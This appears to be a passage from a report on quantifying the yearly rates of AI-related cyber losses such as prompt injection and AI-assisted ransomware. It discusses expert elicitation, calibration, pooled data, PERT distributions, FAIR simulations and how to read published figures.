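Each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round for the ransomware model alone, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight models. They compared its estimates with the human ones on the ransomware model. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

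The researchers gave all nine experts equal weight and did not score them on known answers. Instead, they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people should if they know they are outliers. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and that expert may have overlooked the baseline.

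### What the experts disagreed about

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage, than about the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

The experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier, since the supplier LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a supplier by using old ransomware code that is freely available. Sceptics replied that victims take a threat seriously only if the group has a reputation. The experts thought AI could help each group attempt more attacks by automating much of the slow technical work, but some doubted that criminals would want the extra attention. They also disagreed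 about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

Most of these disagreements are about how criminals behave, so better tests of AI models would not resolve them. The same is true of prompt injection. Researchers can measure how often a model obeys an injected instruction, but an expert still has to judge how many criminals will bother to send one.

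### Do experts anchor on famous demonstrations?

One objection to using experts is that they start from the cases they remember, which in AI security are mostly demonstrations. An expert who has read about dozens of successful attacks on well-known products may start from a high rate and adjust it too little. The error could be large, since Wang and colleagues' catalogue has 76 demonstrated prompt injections and only 2 with recorded victims. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own work, where the experts who reviewed a finished baseline may have stayed close to its numbers. They suggest having several experts each build a model from scratch and then try to agree.

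In expert elicitation, private estimates stop one confident speaker from influencing the rest, but they don't help if all the experts have read the same headlines. Splitting the question into parts is more useful. An expert can estimate how many injected messages arrive, how often the model follows them and how often that causes a loss, and the analyst can replace the second estimate with test results.

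Test questions can reveal whether experts confuse demonstrated attacks with attacks that caused losses. For example, an analyst could ask how many of the 82 prompt injections in the catalogue are recorded as having harmed someone in real use. An expert who answers 40 is probably counting demonstrations as losses. The question works only on experts who haven't seen the answer, so a real test would need unpublished data.

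Rejecting expert judgement would not remove bias, because the alternative is a public record that depends on press coverage and probably misses most losses. Bias is still a good reason to test experts, and to be wary of rankings such as OWASP's, which gives untested votes three times the weight of the data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists, some of whom suggested using experienced forecasters as a partial substitute for domain experts. It is not yet clear whether forecasters can judge highly technical questions about AI.

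### Checking a range against what happens

A simple test of a forecaster's ranges is coverage, the share that contain the true value. Out of twenty 90% ranges, about 18 should contain it. If only 16 do, it may be bad luck, because a calibrated forecaster would get 16 or fewer 13% of the time. If only 14 do, the forecaster is probably overconfident, because a calibrated one would get 14 or fewer about 1% of the time.

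Coverage alone rewards vagueness, because a range of zero to a million losses will always contain the answer. A scoring rule also takes into account how much probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For counts, a common choice is the logarithmic score:

score = −ln(probability the forecast gave to the observed count)

Lower scores are better. The next table scores three forecasts of the number of losses an insurer will have in a year. The first two have a mean of 2 losses, but one is based on independent losses and the other on clustered losses, as in the earlier example with s = 0.5.

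| Forecast | If there are no losses | If there are 2 | If there are 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2.0 | 1.3 | 10.2 |
| Negative binomial, s = 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Equal chance of every count from 0 to 99 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The Poisson forecast does best in an ordinary year, but a single year with 10 losses outweighs its advantage from several good years. The vague forecast narrowly beats the other two in the year with 10 losses, but it does much worse than both in the years with none or 2. Over many forecasts, people get the best average logarithmic score by reporting their honest probabilities. Calleo notes critics' objection that the calibration score in Cooke's method lacks this property.

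Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models for AI catastrophes can't be tested in this way, because the catastrophes have not happened. Forecasts of prompt injection and drift are easier to test because losses do occur, but they can only be scored on events that somebody counts. A forecaster who accurately predicts next year's entries in a database may still not know the true rate of losses.

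### Why one firm can't test its own rate

Suppose one consultant tells a firm to expect 0.1 losses a year and another says 0.3. The firm then has five years without a loss. The probability of this is e^(−0.5), or 61%, at the lower rate and e^(−1.5), or 22%, at the higher rate, so the five years favour the lower rate by less than 3 to 1. The firm would need about 15 years without a loss to reach 20 to 1, and by then it would be using different AI systems.

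Pooling data across firms would distinguish the two rates much faster. Among 200 similar firms, the expected number of losses in a single year is 20 at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one. If losses are independent, the count would nearly always be between 12 and 29 at the lower rate and between 45 and 76 at the higher one, so one year of data would be enough.

But firms that use the same model can all suffer losses from the same flaw. With clustering at s = 1, the lower rate would produce 60 or more losses in about 5% of years, and the higher rate would produce 20 or fewer in 29% of years. So an insurer that pools its customers' records should also note which model each customer uses and count how many separate flaws caused the losses.

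### When the rate keeps changing

A rate can also go out of date while the analyst is still collecting data. Murray and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may no longer describe the current situation, although they often had to use such sources. Their example is the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal data but now increasingly only steals data. Jackson and colleagues criticise most current risk models for assuming a fixed attack against a fixed defence. The FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* argues that a firm's exposure changes too quickly for periodic assessments to keep up, for instance because departments start using an approved tool for new purposes.

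Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 firms start the year with a rate of 0.1 losses per firm a year, and that the rate doubles every six months. It reaches 0.4 by the end of the year but averages only about 0.22, so the firms have about 43 losses that year. An insurer that expects 43 again next year will face about 173 if the growth continues.

The insurer could get a more up-to-date estimate by using only the most recent quarter, but the range would be wider. That quarter would contain about 17 losses, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.54. Rates can fall just as fast, for example when a supplier fixes a flaw for all its customers at once. An estimate should therefore include a date and a list of the changes that would make it invalid, such as a new model or new permissions for an agent.

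### Forecasting incident counts

Participants in a forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, with faster growth from 2021. They projected that the number of recorded incidents per year would be 6 to 11 times as high by 2030, or growth of about 43% to 62% a year for five years.

To check the method, the team trained it on earlier years and compared its predictions for 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the actual totals. It did not beat a simple extension of the recent average in every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. Three years are too few to test a 90% range. If the years were independent, ranges that contain the actual total 90% of the time would do so in all three years 73% of the time, and ranges that contain it only 60% of the time would still do so 22% of the time. The team also used the errors from these years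 to adjust its ranges, so these years are not an independent test.

The forecast covers broad groups of incidents, such as misuse and misinformation, and gives no separate figure for any of the three threats. It also predicts what the database will record, which depends partly on how much time its editors have. A regulator could use it to estimate how many reports its staff will need to read, but it can't be used to price insurance.

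### When a wide range is enough

A firm often needs to know only whether the rate is above or below a certain value. Suppose a control costs $50,000 a year and halves the rate of a $1 million loss. It pays for itself if

rate × $1,000,000 × 0.5 > $50,000

which means a rate above 0.1 losses a year. If the firm is confident that the rate is between 0.001 and 0.05, it should not buy the control for this purpose, since even at 0.05 it would save only $25,000 a year on average. The range is 50-fold, but narrowing it would not change the decision.

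The same range can also justify spending money. A setting that costs $500 a year and has the same effect breaks even at 0.001 losses a year, so it is worth buying at any rate in the range. A range of 0.05 to 0.2 is only fourfold but doesn't settle whether to buy the $50,000 control. Neither does the earlier range of 0.0001 to 20 for an e-mail assistant.

The break-even point also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss could be $3 million, the expensive control would break even at a rate of 0.033 a year, which is within the firm's range. A firm that could not survive such a loss might reasonably buy the control even if it costs more than it saves on average.

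Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two risk models can give very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which control reduces it most. That answer may be all a firm with a fixed budget needs.

### How FAIR simulations use a range

When a decision depends on the details, analysts who use FAIR usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with random inputs. For each simulated year, the computer draws a loss frequency from the analyst's range, draws the number of losses at that frequency, draws a cost for each loss and adds up the costs. The analyst can read off the average yearly cost and the share of years in which the cost exceeds, say, $1 million. Rerunning the simulation with a lower loss frequency shows how much a control would save.

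Enríquez (2025) argues in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* that quantitative methods like this are better than colour-coded risk charts, which can turn risk management into a "checklist placebo". A simulation's results are still only as reliable as its input ranges. Smilanich and Gust explain in *FAIR Cyber Risk Analysis for AI Part 1* that an analyst first checks whether the event has happened at the organisation before and, if not, considers how often to expect it. For a rare threat, that estimate again relies on expert judgement.

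Many simulations turn a lowest, a most likely and a highest value into a PERT distribution, whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an analyst enters 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 loss a year as the lowest, most likely and highest values. The average is 0.17, or 17 times the most likely value. If the analyst raises the highest value from 1 to 2, the average almost doubles, to 0.34. With a range this wide, the result depends almost entirely on the highest value, for which there is usually the least evidence.

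A default value can be just as misleading. Elastic's *A FAIR perspective on generative AI risks and frameworks* works through an invented case in which a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot leak data. It notes that without data the range may run from 0% to 100%, and that 50% is often used as the most likely value. If an analyst used 50% as the chance that an attack succeeds, a firm that received 40 attempts a year would expect 20 losses. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, models obeyed only 1.6% of injections found on the web, and not every obeyed instruction causes a loss.

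Sampling each input separately can also make extreme years look too rare, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the inputs for each run from the same expert.

### Where published figures come from

Several published numbers look like yearly rates for AI threats. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* gives "a 5% probability in the next year" of employees leaking sensitive information through a chatbot, but labels this an example of what an analysis produces. The figure also describes a mistake by employees, so it would not be a rate of prompt injection even if it came from data.

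Other figures are real measurements, but of something other than yearly rates. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that one in 10 injection attempts got past basic safeguards in a month-long contest run by the security company Pangea, in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts. This is a success rate per attempt among people invited to attack. OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) summarises a study in which 88% of participants exploited a chatbot. That is a share of people, and the OECD's monitor lists the case as a hazard because nobody was harmed. Palo Alto Networks quotes a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that improper use of generative AI across borders will cause more than 40% of AI-related data breaches by 2027. That share can't be converted into a rate without the total number of AI-related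 breaches.

Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, suggests that an organisation running several language model applications without monitoring their prompts would have 1 to 3 loss events a year, at $250,000 to $2 million each. It says it based the estimate on growing interest among attackers, poor detection and rapid adoption, and it cites no figures from outside reports. The consultancy calls the estimate illustrative and "not actuarially derived".

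A rough comparison with the public record suggests that the consultancy's estimate is too high for prompt injection alone. If only 1,000 organisations fitted the description, they would suffer 1,000 to 3,000 losses a year. Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains about 1.1 losses a year worldwide, so at most about 0.1% of losses would be recorded there, compared with an estimated 3% of ordinary cyber incidents that reach public databases. A share that low is possible, particularly as the consultancy also counts other data leaks, but a buyer should ask for evidence, because the value of a control depends heavily on the rate. The $50,000 control from the earlier example would save $500,000 at one loss a year but would not pay for itself at 0.05 losses a year.

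An insurer's figure deserves more weight if it is calculated by dividing claims for AI losses by policy-years. Trout and colleagues found that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80%. This is closer to an insurer's view than the other figures here, but it describes a trend, so an underwriter would still need a starting rate to use it.
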